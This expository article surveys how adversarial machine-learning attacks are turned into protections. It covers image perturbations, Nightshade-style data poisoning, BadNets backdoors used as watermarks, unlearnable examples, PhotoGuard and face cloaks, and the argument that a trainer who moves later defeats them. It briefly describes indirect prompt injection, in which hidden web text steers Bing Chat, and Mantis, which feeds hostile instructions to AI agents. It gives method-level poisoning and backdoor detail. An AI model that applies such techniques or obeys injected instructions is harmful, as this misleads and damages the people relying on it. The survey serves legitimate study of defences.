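# Turning Offensive Machine Learning Techniques into Protective Ones

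## Four attacks and how they are turned to protection

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from example data rather than following hand-written rules. An attacker alters either the input to a finished model or the data used to train it, so that the model gives an output its developer did not intend. For most of the field's history, researchers assumed that anyone making such changes was malicious. Since the late 2010s, they have also adapted the same techniques to protect people such as a photographer who does not want a portrait in a training set, a company that hopes to recognise a stolen copy of its model, or the administrator of a server that an AI agent is trying to break into.

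Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, surveyed the part of this work that concerns images and video. They describe it as an inversion, in which the model's failure becomes the purpose instead of the harm. The *protector* is the party who uses an attack technique to protect something. The *target* is the model, or the person running it, that the technique should hinder or expose. The mathematics doesn't determine which of the two is in the right, since a method that lets an artist damage a scraper's model would also let a vandal damage a hospital's.

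### The attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to mislead a model while people barely notice it. If f is an image classifier, x a picture and δ the change, then f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), although the two pictures look alike. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the best-known early examples, in which a network classified pictures of quite different things as "ostrich" after each was altered too faintly for a person to see. The change is calculated rather than random. Anyone with access to the model's internals can work out how its output responds to each pixel, then shift every pixel very slightly in the direction that pushes the output towards a wrong answer.

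Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker changes the training data so that the model behaves wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Spam filters can be poisoned too. An attacker sends spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary email, and the filter trains on it, learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and blocks legitimate email.

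A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a special sticker. They poisoned the training set by adding pictures that had the trigger and a false label. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor also survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network from American to Swedish signs, and the trigger cut the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average. This persistence is alarming for someone who buys a model, but it suits an owner who wants a mark that stays in stolen copies.

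Prompt injection works on language models because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so text planted in the material can act as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed this with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The paper calls this technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the model will find it and never communicates with the model directly.

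### Surrogates, transfer and adaptive responses

Computing a perturbation requires access to a model, and a protector seldom has access to the model they want to mislead. The owner of a portrait, for example, cannot inspect the face recognition service that will index it. The protector instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on transfer, the success of a perturbation made on one model against a different one. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks trained on different data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) made it a practical attack on commercial services. The researchers trained substitutes for image classifiers run by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Inputs computed on the substitutes misled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

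Transfer still works on current models, though unevenly. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed images on three openly available models and tested them on ten leading commercial models that handle both pictures and text. The average success rate was 77.1%, compared with 36.2% for an older method using the same three surrogates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 60% on GPT-6 Astra. These rates are good enough for an attacker, who can discard failures and try again, but a protector has one picture, which must work against a service that nobody on the protector's side can test, and perhaps against several.

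Disturbing training poses a further difficulty. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, tools for artists such as Glaze and Nightshade have to influence the future training of large models whose design and settings the artist does not know, rather than one decision of one fixed classifier. High transfer rates against finished models are weak evidence that a tool can do this.

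An adaptive response is a countermeasure chosen by someone who knows about a protection and acts after it is in place. The idea comes from research on defending classifiers, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for testing every proposed defence against an attack built after the defence was fully specified and with knowledge of how it worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though all of them had come with an attempt at adaptive testing. Someone who releases a perturbed picture uses an attacker's technique but is in the same position as those defenders, because the picture is public and anyone may study it for as long as they like.

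### The common form of a protective perturbation

Zhang and colleagues give one template for nearly all the methods in their survey. The owner of a picture x releases an altered version T(x), which has to meet two conditions:

d(x, T(x)) ≤ ε

F(g(T(x))) ≠ y

In the first line, d measures the distance between the original and the released version, and ε is the budget, small enough that the picture keeps its value for people. In the second, F is the unwanted system and y is the output its operator built it to produce. The operator may apply a manipulation g to the picture between release and use, and F must still fail.

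Two papers can both report that F fails and mean very different things, depending on what g may be. If g does nothing, the second line describes a static test, in which an unchanged system processes the protected picture. If g can include compression, resizing and re-encoding, the test also covers what any social platform does to an upload, protected or not. The demanding version also allows purification, in which another model removes the perturbation from the picture, and changes to the training procedure that make the perturbation harmless.

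Provenance methods aim to prove where something came from or how someone used it, rather than to make the misuse fail, since it may already have happened. The second condition becomes V(g(T(x))) = 1, where V is a verifier, a test that should still find the owner's mark after the manipulation. A verifier that returned 1 for every picture or model would meet this condition, so V must also return 0 where the mark is absent, even when someone has tried to make it return 1.

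### One portrait in five stages

The survey follows a single portrait photo after its owner posts it online. A recognition service may index the face and link it to a name. To prevent this, the owner can run the photo through a privacy filter such as Fawkes before uploading it. Fawkes uses surrogate models, which stand in for the service's own recogniser, to alter the photo so that the face's numerical representation moves towards another person's.

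A scraper may also add the photo to a training set. The defense here is unlearnable examples, which are data altered so that a model trained on them does badly on clean data. F is now the whole training run, and y is a working model. Some of these methods plant a signal that is easier to learn than the features of the face. The model learns this signal, which ordinary photographs lack, and learns little that is useful about faces.

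The next misuse requires no training, because an existing image generator can edit the portrait to put the person into scenes that never happened. A safeguard such as PhotoGuard alters the portrait beforehand so that the edit comes out wrong. At the fourth stage, bots that collect photos must pass the platform's human-verification challenge. An adversarial CAPTCHA adds a perturbation that makes software misread the challenge while people can still solve it. This is the only one of the four defenses that leaves the portrait itself unchanged.

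Finally, as copies of the picture circulate, the owner may want to show where it came from or that a company trained on it. Radioactive Data makes small, optimised changes to images that leave a statistical trace in models later trained on them. An owner who wanted all of these protections would have to fit most of them into the same photo under one budget ε. Zhang and colleagues found almost no research on how such signals interfere with one another.

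### Three aims and three questions

Privacy filters, unlearnable examples and generative safeguards try to spoil an unwanted use. Provenance marks produce evidence, as do watermarks that an owner plants in a model as a backdoor. CAPTCHAs control access, as do schemes in which a secret key restores a function that fails for everyone else. So does Mantis, which feeds hostile instructions to AI agents intruding on a server. Success means something different for each aim. Protections that try to spoil a use can succeed by making it expensive, but evidence that is only suggestive may be worthless in a dispute. Zhang and colleagues want the field to stop promising absolute prevention and to measure the cost a protection imposes, the authorization it can grant or withhold, and the evidence it leaves.

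Whether a method is likely to protect as claimed depends a good deal on who acts last. With a published photo, that is the target's operator, who has the file and unlimited attempts. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) notes that the protector has only one chance to protect an image. A website has an advantage because it can replace its challenges later, and a server can choose its reply after the visitor has arrived.

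The owner of a watermarked model knows the trigger and the thief does not, which offsets some of the thief's advantage in moving second. A perturbation usually provides no such secret, because all of it is in the released picture. But a secret trigger is awkward to use in a dispute, because a neutral party needs evidence it can reproduce, and once the trigger is public, the next thief can train it away.

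Each of these protections harms different people when it fails. A failed privacy filter harms the person who trusted it and posted the photo. A CAPTCHA that is too hard shuts out legitimate visitors. An ownership test that gives a false positive harms a developer who took nothing. Someone may also cause a false positive deliberately, by building evidence that passes the test and using it to claim that an independent model was stolen. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a provenance scheme hard to deploy unless it settles who may run the test, what secrets they must reveal, how they report uncertainty and how the accused can contest the result.

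### From 2013 to 2026

Researchers took some years to use perturbations for protection. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013, and the earliest protective design in the survey's tables that perturbs images against software is a CAPTCHA from 2017. Researchers adapted backdoors faster. *BadNets* appeared in August 2017, and by February 2018 *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) had proposed using backdoors to watermark neural networks. In reply that September, *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) acknowledged that backdoors could serve good purposes, then described attacks on watermarking.

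Fawkes and Radioactive Data followed in 2020, and the first work to use the name "unlearnable examples" appeared in 2021. PhotoGuard and Glaze came out in 2023, the same year as indirect prompt injection, and Nightshade and Mantis in 2024. By 2026, makers of image generators had adopted much the same method that artists had used against the generators. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes that a company perturb the images its service produces so that a rival cannot train a good imitation on them.

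The August 2026 survey is the broadest check so far on whether these protections work. Its main finding is that most have been tested only against static or weakly adaptive opponents, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. In its comparison tables, 25 of 48 methods for unlearnable examples are labeled "non-adaptive", and only 5 of 16 CAPTCHA designs were tested against a solver that adjusted to them. Generative safeguards look better, with 18 of 34 tested against an informed countermeasure, but the label means only that researchers ran such a test, and the protection may have weakened badly under it. Only three of those 34 had a trial involving an outside service, as opposed to a study with human viewers, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of sustained use for any of them.

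## The case for spoiling data taken without permission

People who alter their pictures before posting them mostly do so because they have no other say in how the pictures are used. Once a picture is online, a scraper, a program that copies material from the web in bulk, can add it to a training set without the owner's permission. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Glaze* that working artists can either stop posting samples and lose their main way of finding customers, or keep posting and supply the training data. Their conference slides give the example of the painter Kelly McKernan. LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, contains more than 50 of McKernan's paintings, and McKernan did not agree to this or receive any payment or credit.

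Legal remedies exist, but they come after the misuse. Zhang and colleagues cite *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, both filed in 2023 against the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, as typical examples. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and to honour copyright reservations that software can read. These rules help only if developers comply. Much the same is true of opt-out lists and robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers what to avoid. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that compliance is voluntary and that outsiders have no reliable way to check it.

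Owners can therefore change what the scraper gets by perturbing their pictures. Whoever trains on a perturbed picture or edits it gets a worse result, and has to spend time and money finding out why. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* that this cannot stop a determined forger, who could always use Photoshop. But they argue that generative models let people forge images without skill or expensive equipment, and that a perturbation can restore some of the difficulty. On this view, a protection only has to take more time and money from the taker than from the owner.

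### Glaze and style mimicry

Glaze, a program from the University of Chicago, is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. To do this, a copier collects about 20 works by one artist and uses them to fine-tune an open image generator, which means training the finished model further on that small set. In 2023 this took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The generator will then make new pictures in that style on request. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

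A text-to-image generator relies on an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. During training, the generator learns to predict a picture's features from its caption, so if the captions include an artist's name, it learns which features go with that name. Glaze alters the artist's work so that the encoder outputs features belonging partly to another style, and the generator learns to associate those features with the artist's name.

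The privacy filter Fawkes already did something similar for faces, but it failed against mimicry even when the perturbation was plainly visible. Shan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the encoders record. Face recognition only requires telling people apart, so a recogniser's features mostly describe identity. Image generation requires reproducing the whole picture, so a generator's features also cover objects, positions and colours. Because the perturbation must stay small, changing all these features at once wastes most of it on features unrelated to style. Changing style alone would work better, but nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Glaze works without one by comparing the artwork with a copy that differs from it in style and little else.

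The program first chooses the other style. It averages the features of the artist's works and compares the result with the same average for each of a large set of candidate styles (1,119 in the experiments). It then picks one at random from those whose distance from the artist lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's would achieve little, since few viewers would notice an Impressionist painting shift towards Fauvism.

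Next, an image generator repaints the artwork in the chosen style, keeping the subject and composition. This copy serves only as a reference, and the artist never publishes it.

Finally, Glaze searches for a perturbation δ that brings the original artwork x close to the restyled copy r, as measured by the encoder Φ. It minimises this loss:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(r)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the perturbed artwork and those of the restyled copy. The two pictures share their content and differ mostly in style, so the perturbation acts mainly on style. The second term uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. It is zero while the visible change stays under the limit p, and grows beyond that limit at a rate set by α. Shan and colleagues used p = 0.05 and 500 steps of optimisation, which took 1.2 minutes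 per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The features move only part of the way, but that may be enough. A face recogniser picks one name from a fixed list, so a small shift in features often leaves its answer unchanged. A generator's output varies continuously, so any shift in the learned style shows up in the picture. A mimic also needs a close likeness, and someone who wants a realist portrait has no use for one with traces of Van Gogh's brushwork.

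For the main test, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on works by historical painters and by four living artists, who supplied unpublished pieces. They showed artists four originals beside four imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. For the living artists, raters called it successful in 94.3% of cases with Glaze and 4.6% without. For the historical painters, they called it successful in 93.3% of cases with Glaze. The success rate stayed above 90% when the mimic's encoder differed from the one Glaze had used, and above 92% on Scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model the researchers could not inspect. The rate was 87.2% when the artist had treated only a quarter of the works in the mimic's training set.

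Any bad imitation counted as a success for Glaze, whatever made it bad, so these percentages can overstate its effect. With a weaker generator, DALL·E-mega, raters credited "protection" in 31.9% of cases where the living artists' works had not been treated with Glaze. The same figure for Stable Diffusion was under 5%, so the problem hardly affects that result. Glaze clearly spoiled the imitations people could make with Stable Diffusion in early 2023.

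Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat Glaze by adding noise, compressing the pictures and retraining the encoder. They reported that its success rate stayed above 85%, though other researchers have since found stronger attacks. Shan's team did not expect the protection to last indefinitely, and warned that a mimic could still use works downloaded before Glaze existed. The 2023 experiments included Van Gogh among the historical painters. The developers now state on Glaze's website that the tool is less effective, or not effective at all, for styles that base models such as SDXL have already learned, including Van Gogh's. The project's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, lists changes in version 2.1 to resist a new attack, though an update cannot protect copies that scrapers already hold.

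### Nightshade and the scarcity of training images

Glaze works when treated pictures make up a substantial share of a small training set. A base model, the general-purpose generator that others later fine-tune, trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, so one artist's works are too small a share to have much effect. Research on classifiers suggested that a poisoner would have to control 5% of the data to plant a backdoor and 20% to do general damage. For an image generator, that would mean tens of millions of pictures.

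Nightshade, from the same Chicago laboratory, relies on the small number of training pictures for any one concept. To change what a model draws for "dragon", a poisoner has to outweigh only the pictures of dragons it was trained on, rather than the whole training set. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. "Dragon" appeared with 0.049% and "alien" with 0.0087%. The shares rose when related words were counted too, but over 92% of concepts stayed under 0.2%.

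In a crude version of the attack, the poisoner posts unaltered pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the experiments, which Shan and colleagues first posted in October 2023, 1,000 such pairs per concept made three pretrained generators draw the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But a filter that checks whether captions match pictures caught 89% of the pairs, and a person would notice the mismatch immediately.

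Nightshade hides the mismatch and makes each picture more effective. To turn "dog" into "cat", it first collects real photographs of dogs whose captions are strongly about dogs. It then prompts a generator many times with "a photo of a cat" to get a set of typical, rather uniform cats. It pairs each dog photograph with one of these cats and computes a perturbation that moves the dog's features towards the cat's. The loss has the same form as Glaze's, with the generated cat in place of the restyled artwork and a slightly looser visual limit of 0.07. The generator trains on the word "dog" together with the features of a cat, although people still see a dog with a correct caption.

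The poisoned pictures are effective because they all push the model in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in pose, lighting, background and caption, so their effects on the model during training partly cancel out. A lack of uniformity may explain why reusing Glaze's perturbations did poorly. It took about 800 pictures to poison a concept that way, hardly fewer than with the crude method.

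With Nightshade, 50 poisoned pictures changed the output of four generators 70–80% of the time, and 200 did so more than 84% of the time. The generators included SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion. At around 100 pictures, SDXL mostly drew the wrong object. Even 25 poisoned pictures reduced quality, and participants in a user study found only 40% of the apparently correct outputs usable. When the protector's surrogate was a different generator from the target, 200 pictures still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

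The small numbers depend partly on the set-up. For the pretrained generators, Shan and colleagues poisoned an update of 100,000 clean pictures to a finished model, since companies commonly extend an existing model rather than start again. About 0.1% of captions mention dogs, so an update of that size contains roughly 100 clean dog pictures, the same as the number of poisoned ones. For a model trained from scratch, the required number rose in proportion to the clean data and came to about 2% of the pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held across LAION-Aesthetic, it would take about 12,500 poisoned pictures for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". A group of fantasy illustrators might manage the first number, but the second would require a very large picture library. In both cases, the poisoning works only if the scraper collects the pictures.

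The damage also spreads to related words, which matters because a company could otherwise replace "dog" with "puppy" in its users' prompts and carry on. A generator handles words as points in a space where related meanings lie close together, and what it learns at one point affects its neighbours. Shan and colleagues measured how often a poisoned SDXL failed on concepts at various distances from the poisoned one:

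| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts at that distance | Failures, 100 poisoned pictures | Failures, 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows background error, since unpoisoned models also failed on up to 8% of prompts. The poison also spreads to some concepts that are associated with the target but not close to it in meaning. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, but not imitations of Van Gogh.

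Poisoning many concepts at once degrades the whole model. After attacks on 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, SDXL's outputs matched their prompts less well than those of a generator from 2017, even for prompts nobody had attacked. The proportion of poisoned data was high, with 25,000 poisoned pictures beside 100,000 clean ones. The result shows that independent protectors can add to one another's effect without coordinating, but it is little evidence of what a few hundred of them could do to a full-sized training run.

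The argument for Nightshade as a protection is that it could deter companies from training on pictures without permission. Shan and colleagues don't expect every treated picture to end up in a training set, or every owner to take part. They argue that a company which has trained on poisoned data can do little except go back to an older version of its model, because methods for making a model forget particular data don't scale to generators of this size. In their tests, a poisoned concept still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean pictures. Filtering the data in advance means checking millions or billions of pictures, and the filters they tried found less than half of the poison, even when they also discarded a tenth of the clean data. A company facing these difficulties might prefer to buy a licence.

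They add that even a perfect detector would serve the owner, because a company that finds the treated pictures and throws them out has done what the owner asked. This is the best part of the argument, since discarding those pictures is the most obvious countermeasure. It fails if the company can easily clean a picture and train on it. Treating pictures also deters only companies that expect it to harm their models. The tables compiled by Zhang and colleagues show that Glaze has been evaluated on a system outside its makers' control, while Nightshade has not.

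### Unlearnable examples

Glaze and Nightshade teach a generator something false, whereas unlearnable examples are meant to leave a model with nothing useful to learn. Most of the work on unlearnable examples concerns classifiers. The best-known method, from *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), adds "error-minimising noise", which reduces a model's error instead of increasing it as an ordinary adversarial perturbation does.

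When a classifier trains on a labelled picture, the training program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce it. A picture the model already gets right with confidence has a loss near zero, so the program barely adjusts the parameters. If noise brings the loss near zero before the model has learned anything about the picture's contents, the model never learns them.

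Huang and colleagues find the noise by solving one minimisation inside another:

min over θ of E [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is a classifier with parameters θ, x a picture, y its correct label, L the loss and E the average over the data. The inner minimisation adjusts the noise δ to reduce the current classifier's loss on the picture, and the outer one trains the classifier on the noisy pictures to reduce the same loss. The program alternates between them, training for a few steps and then updating the noise, until the classifier's error falls below a set threshold. In the experiments, no colour value could change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change people do not notice. Adversarial training, the standard defence against ordinary perturbations, has almost the same formula, but its inner step maximises the loss. Because both steps here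 minimise it, the noise becomes a pattern that makes the label very easy to guess.

Such a pattern is a shortcut. If every picture of a ship carries the same faint noise, a network can label ships correctly by detecting the noise and need not learn about hulls and water. This is the class-wise version, which uses one pattern per label. In the sample-wise version, each picture has its own noise, and there is no obvious common pattern. Huang and colleagues explain that case by the low loss alone, which means the treated pictures hardly affect training.

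They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, where random guessing scores 10%. A ResNet-18 network trained on clean pictures reached about 95% on the test set. With sample-wise noise on all the training pictures it reached 19.93%, and with class-wise noise 16.42%. Three other networks, for which the noise had not been computed, scored between 18.89% and 29.00% with sample-wise noise and between 13.45% and 16.93% with class-wise noise. Random noise can also lower accuracy if all pictures of a class share it, but a trainer who stops early still gets a decent model, whereas error-minimising noise kept ResNet-18 below 23% throughout training.

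All of that assumes that the protector treats the entire training set, which an individual can never do. When Huang and colleagues treated 80% of the pictures and left the rest clean, accuracy recovered to 86.85%. The scraper therefore gets a working model, but the protected pictures contribute very little to it. A network trained on the clean 20% alone scored 84.30%, so the treated pictures added only about two and a half points, whereas the same pictures untreated would have added more than ten.

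Whether that satisfies an owner depends on what they were worried about. In a test on faces, Huang and colleagues treated every training photo of 50 people and mixed them with clean photos of 10,525 others. The trained network recognised the 50 in only 16% of new photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. That is close to what someone avoiding a recognition service would want. But the network could still do face verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person. It worked well on the 50 because the network had learned from the clean photos how to compare faces in general. A service that compares faces this way could still match them.

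### Why the noise works

For several years, the usual explanation of unlearnable examples was that the noise acts as a shortcut simple enough for a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted pixel values, to detect. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. First, linear classifiers trained on such data still score over 30% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, while deep networks fall as low as 10%, so the models best suited to a linear shortcut are harmed least by it. Second, some kinds of noise that work well are not linearly separable.

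They propose looking at mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity tells about another. For two quantities Z and Z′ with discrete values it is

I(Z, Z′) = Σ p(z, z′) log [ p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ]

and it equals zero when the two are independent. Zhu and colleagues take Z to be the features that a trained network computes from clean pictures and Z′ the features it computes from the treated versions. If the mutual information is high, what the network learned from treated pictures should carry over to clean ones. If it is low, the network has been learning about something else.

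Their measurements on CIFAR-10 mostly support a link between lost mutual information and lost accuracy. Mutual information was 0.712 for clean data and 0.675 for random noise, which does no harm. It was 0.640 for error-minimising noise, which cut test accuracy to 24.17%, and lower still for the other effective methods. Across methods, the rankings by lost information and by lost accuracy had a correlation of 0.78, so some methods were out of order. Autoregressive noise, for example, had the lowest mutual information of any earlier method but did less damage than four methods with higher values. Mutual information between long lists of numbers is also hard to estimate, although three other estimators gave similar trends.

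Network depth provides a second piece of evidence and addresses the puzzle about linear classifiers. A linear classifier has no feature extractor, so its features are the pixels themselves. The noise can change pixels only slightly, which limits how much mutual information can be lost. In a deep network, each layer can enlarge the difference made by the previous one, so a tiny change in the pixels can become a large change in the features. In the experiments, deeper and more complex networks lost more information and more accuracy.

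A correlation like this could be a side effect of something else, so a more persuasive test is to lower mutual information directly and measure the effect. Zhu and colleagues did this by adding a term to the error-minimising method, and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. They also prove that, if the features within each class roughly follow a bell curve, an upper limit on the mutual information falls as the treated pictures of a class cluster more tightly in feature space. If all treated cat pictures have nearly the same features, those features show that a picture is of a treated cat but hardly anything else about the cat. Their new method therefore pulls pictures of the same class together and keeps different classes apart. ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 9.95%, no better than guessing, although Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the best existing countermeasures still restore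 most of the accuracy.

Other researchers have kept the shortcut explanation and looked for places to put the shortcut where it is harder to remove. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier noise was fragile because it sat in a single domain, usually fine pixel detail, where one kind of filter could remove it. They add a second signal, a slight shift in the brightness of each colour channel, which compression tends to preserve. Both signals push the features of every picture with a given label towards the same wrong class.

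### Blocking edits

Most perturbations against AI editing exploit how latent diffusion models edit pictures. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller set of numbers, called the latent representation. The model adds random noise to this representation, then removes the noise over many steps, guided by the user's text. A decoder turns the result back into pixels.

Salman and colleagues, who made PhotoGuard, attack this process at either of two points. The cheaper attack goes for the encoder Φ:

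minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − z‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where z is the latent representation of, say, a plain grey picture. The photograph looks normal, but the editor starts from something close to a grey rectangle and produces an edit that has little to do with the photograph. The editor still follows the user's text, however. Asked to put two men from a tennis match into a wedding, it drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. The second attack replaces Φ with the entire editing process and z with a grey output picture, so that the perturbation also weakens the effect of the text. The wedding suits disappeared. This takes far more memory, and Salman and colleagues could run the calculation through only a few of the denoising steps.

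For 60 edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Salman and colleagues compared each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the original, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Random noise of equal strength scored 0.75, the encoder attack 0.58 and the diffusion attack 0.50, so both attacks changed the edits much more than random noise did. The score doesn't measure whether the edited picture would still fool somebody, which is what matters to the person in it. Salman and colleagues also computed the perturbations on the same model that did the editing.

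Later designs vary the objective. EditShield, as *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes it, pushes the photo's latent representation as far as possible from the original instead of towards that of a grey image. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) noticed that perturbations people cannot see often stand out in a picture's frequency spectrum, the balance between broad shapes and fine detail. Cleaning programs exploit this. *BlurGuard* therefore blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region to keep the spectrum close to a natural one.

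In *TarPro*, Shen, Quan and colleagues (2025) object that such protections ruin harmless edits along with abusive ones. They train their perturbation on pairs of prompts. If a prompt asks for a harmless change plus something pornographic or violent, editing the protected photo should give the same result as making only the harmless change to the original. If the prompt is harmless, the protected photo should give exactly the same result as the original. This would suit someone who wants others to be able to reuse a picture, but it requires knowing fairly well in advance what abusive prompts look like.

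Dependence on the encoder is a weakness that better optimisation may not fix. *MIRAGE*, a paper from June 2026, reports that existing methods do not protect against some newer editing models. It proposes false moderation instead, which means perturbing the photo so that the editing service's own safety filter rejects it. Salman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the companies developing the editing models, rather than the people posting photos, should provide and maintain this kind of protection.

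## The case that published protections lose to whoever trains next

With all of these tools, the perturbation is set when the owner posts the picture, and whoever collects the picture decides afterwards what to do with it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this order of events gives the collector a decisive advantage. They concluded that no tool that perturbs face photos can protect people's privacy, and that only legislation can.

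### The order of moves

Someone who attacks a finished classifier is working against a model that no longer changes. Someone who protects a picture has to perturb it first, and the perturbation has to work on every system that anyone later applies to the picture.

As before, let F be the unwanted system, including any training its operator does, and y the output the operator wants. The two tasks are then:

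Attacker: for all F there exists δ such that F(x + δ) ≠ y

Protector: there exists δ such that for all F, F(x + δ) ≠ y

The two lines differ only in the order of "for all" and "there exists", but the second is a much stronger claim. The first lets the protector choose a different δ for each model F, while the second requires a single δ that works against every F. Researchers have shown many times that they can fool whatever model they are given, which supports the first line but is no evidence for the second. The trainer has the easy task of finding just one F that works despite the δ the protector chose.

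No perturbation can satisfy "for all F" literally, because people must still be able to recognise the face in the photo, and a machine that saw as people do would recognise it too. In practice, the protector needs a perturbation that defeats every system anyone builds while the photo can still be used to identify the person. Photos of faces remain useful for this for a long time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a model trained on photos of people at 20 reliably recognised them at 30.

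Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game played in rounds. In each round, users post newly perturbed photos, and the trainer adds them to everything collected so far. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but nobody can change the perturbations in photos the trainer already has. If the trainer finds a method in round five that works on the photos from rounds one to three, it can use those photos alone and ignore later ones. A better perturbation released in round six then makes no difference until the user's face has changed. For this reason, the researchers reject the idea of an arms race in which better protections would keep countering better recognisers.

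The argument doesn't cover disguises. When a person alters their appearance in front of a camera, the recogniser is already in place, so the person can adapt to it.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and LowKey in January 2021. Both add a faint perturbation, often called a cloak, to face photos before the user posts them. By April 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times.

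A large recognition service usually identifies people by comparing photos rather than training a new model for each person. It passes every photo it has collected through a feature extractor, which turns a face into a list of numbers, and stores the numbers with a name. When a client submits a new photo, the service computes its numbers too and returns the name attached to the closest stored photo. Cloaks interfere with the stored photos. If all of one woman's stored photos have numbers far from those of her real face, a security camera's picture of her will be closest to a photo of somebody else.

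Both tools compute their cloaks on surrogate models. The original Fawkes, version 0.3, used the WebFace extractor, and version 1.0, from April 2021, used a newer one, Celeb1M.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools at their strongest settings on photos of 530 celebrities. They treated one celebrity as the user, cloaked all of that person's photos in the collected set, and tested the recogniser on new, uncloaked photos. They repeated this for 20 celebrities. With WebFace as the extractor, the cloaks worked well, and the recogniser misidentified 55–77% of the new photos, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

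### One trainer who prepares and one who waits

Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a trainer can cloak as many photos as they like. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked photos of half the celebrities with these tools, then trained WebFace further to produce the same output for the cloaked and original versions. They didn't need to know how the tools worked internally. Afterwards, the model's error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average person, whichever tool they had used.

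The researchers also trained a detector that recognised cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, so it raised very few false alarms and missed very few cloaked photos. A service could use it to discard cloaked photos and keep any others of the same person. The police could use it to find people who are trying to hide. A tool that gave each user a secret random variation might prevent this kind of preparation, but neither tool did so, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider designing one an open problem.

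Secret variation would not stop a trainer who ignores cloaks and adopts better extractors as they appear. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its own surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 raised it to 100% on Celeb1M and also worked on several other established extractors. It failed on MagFace, published in March 2021, and on an extractor that the researchers adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on the adapted CLIP.

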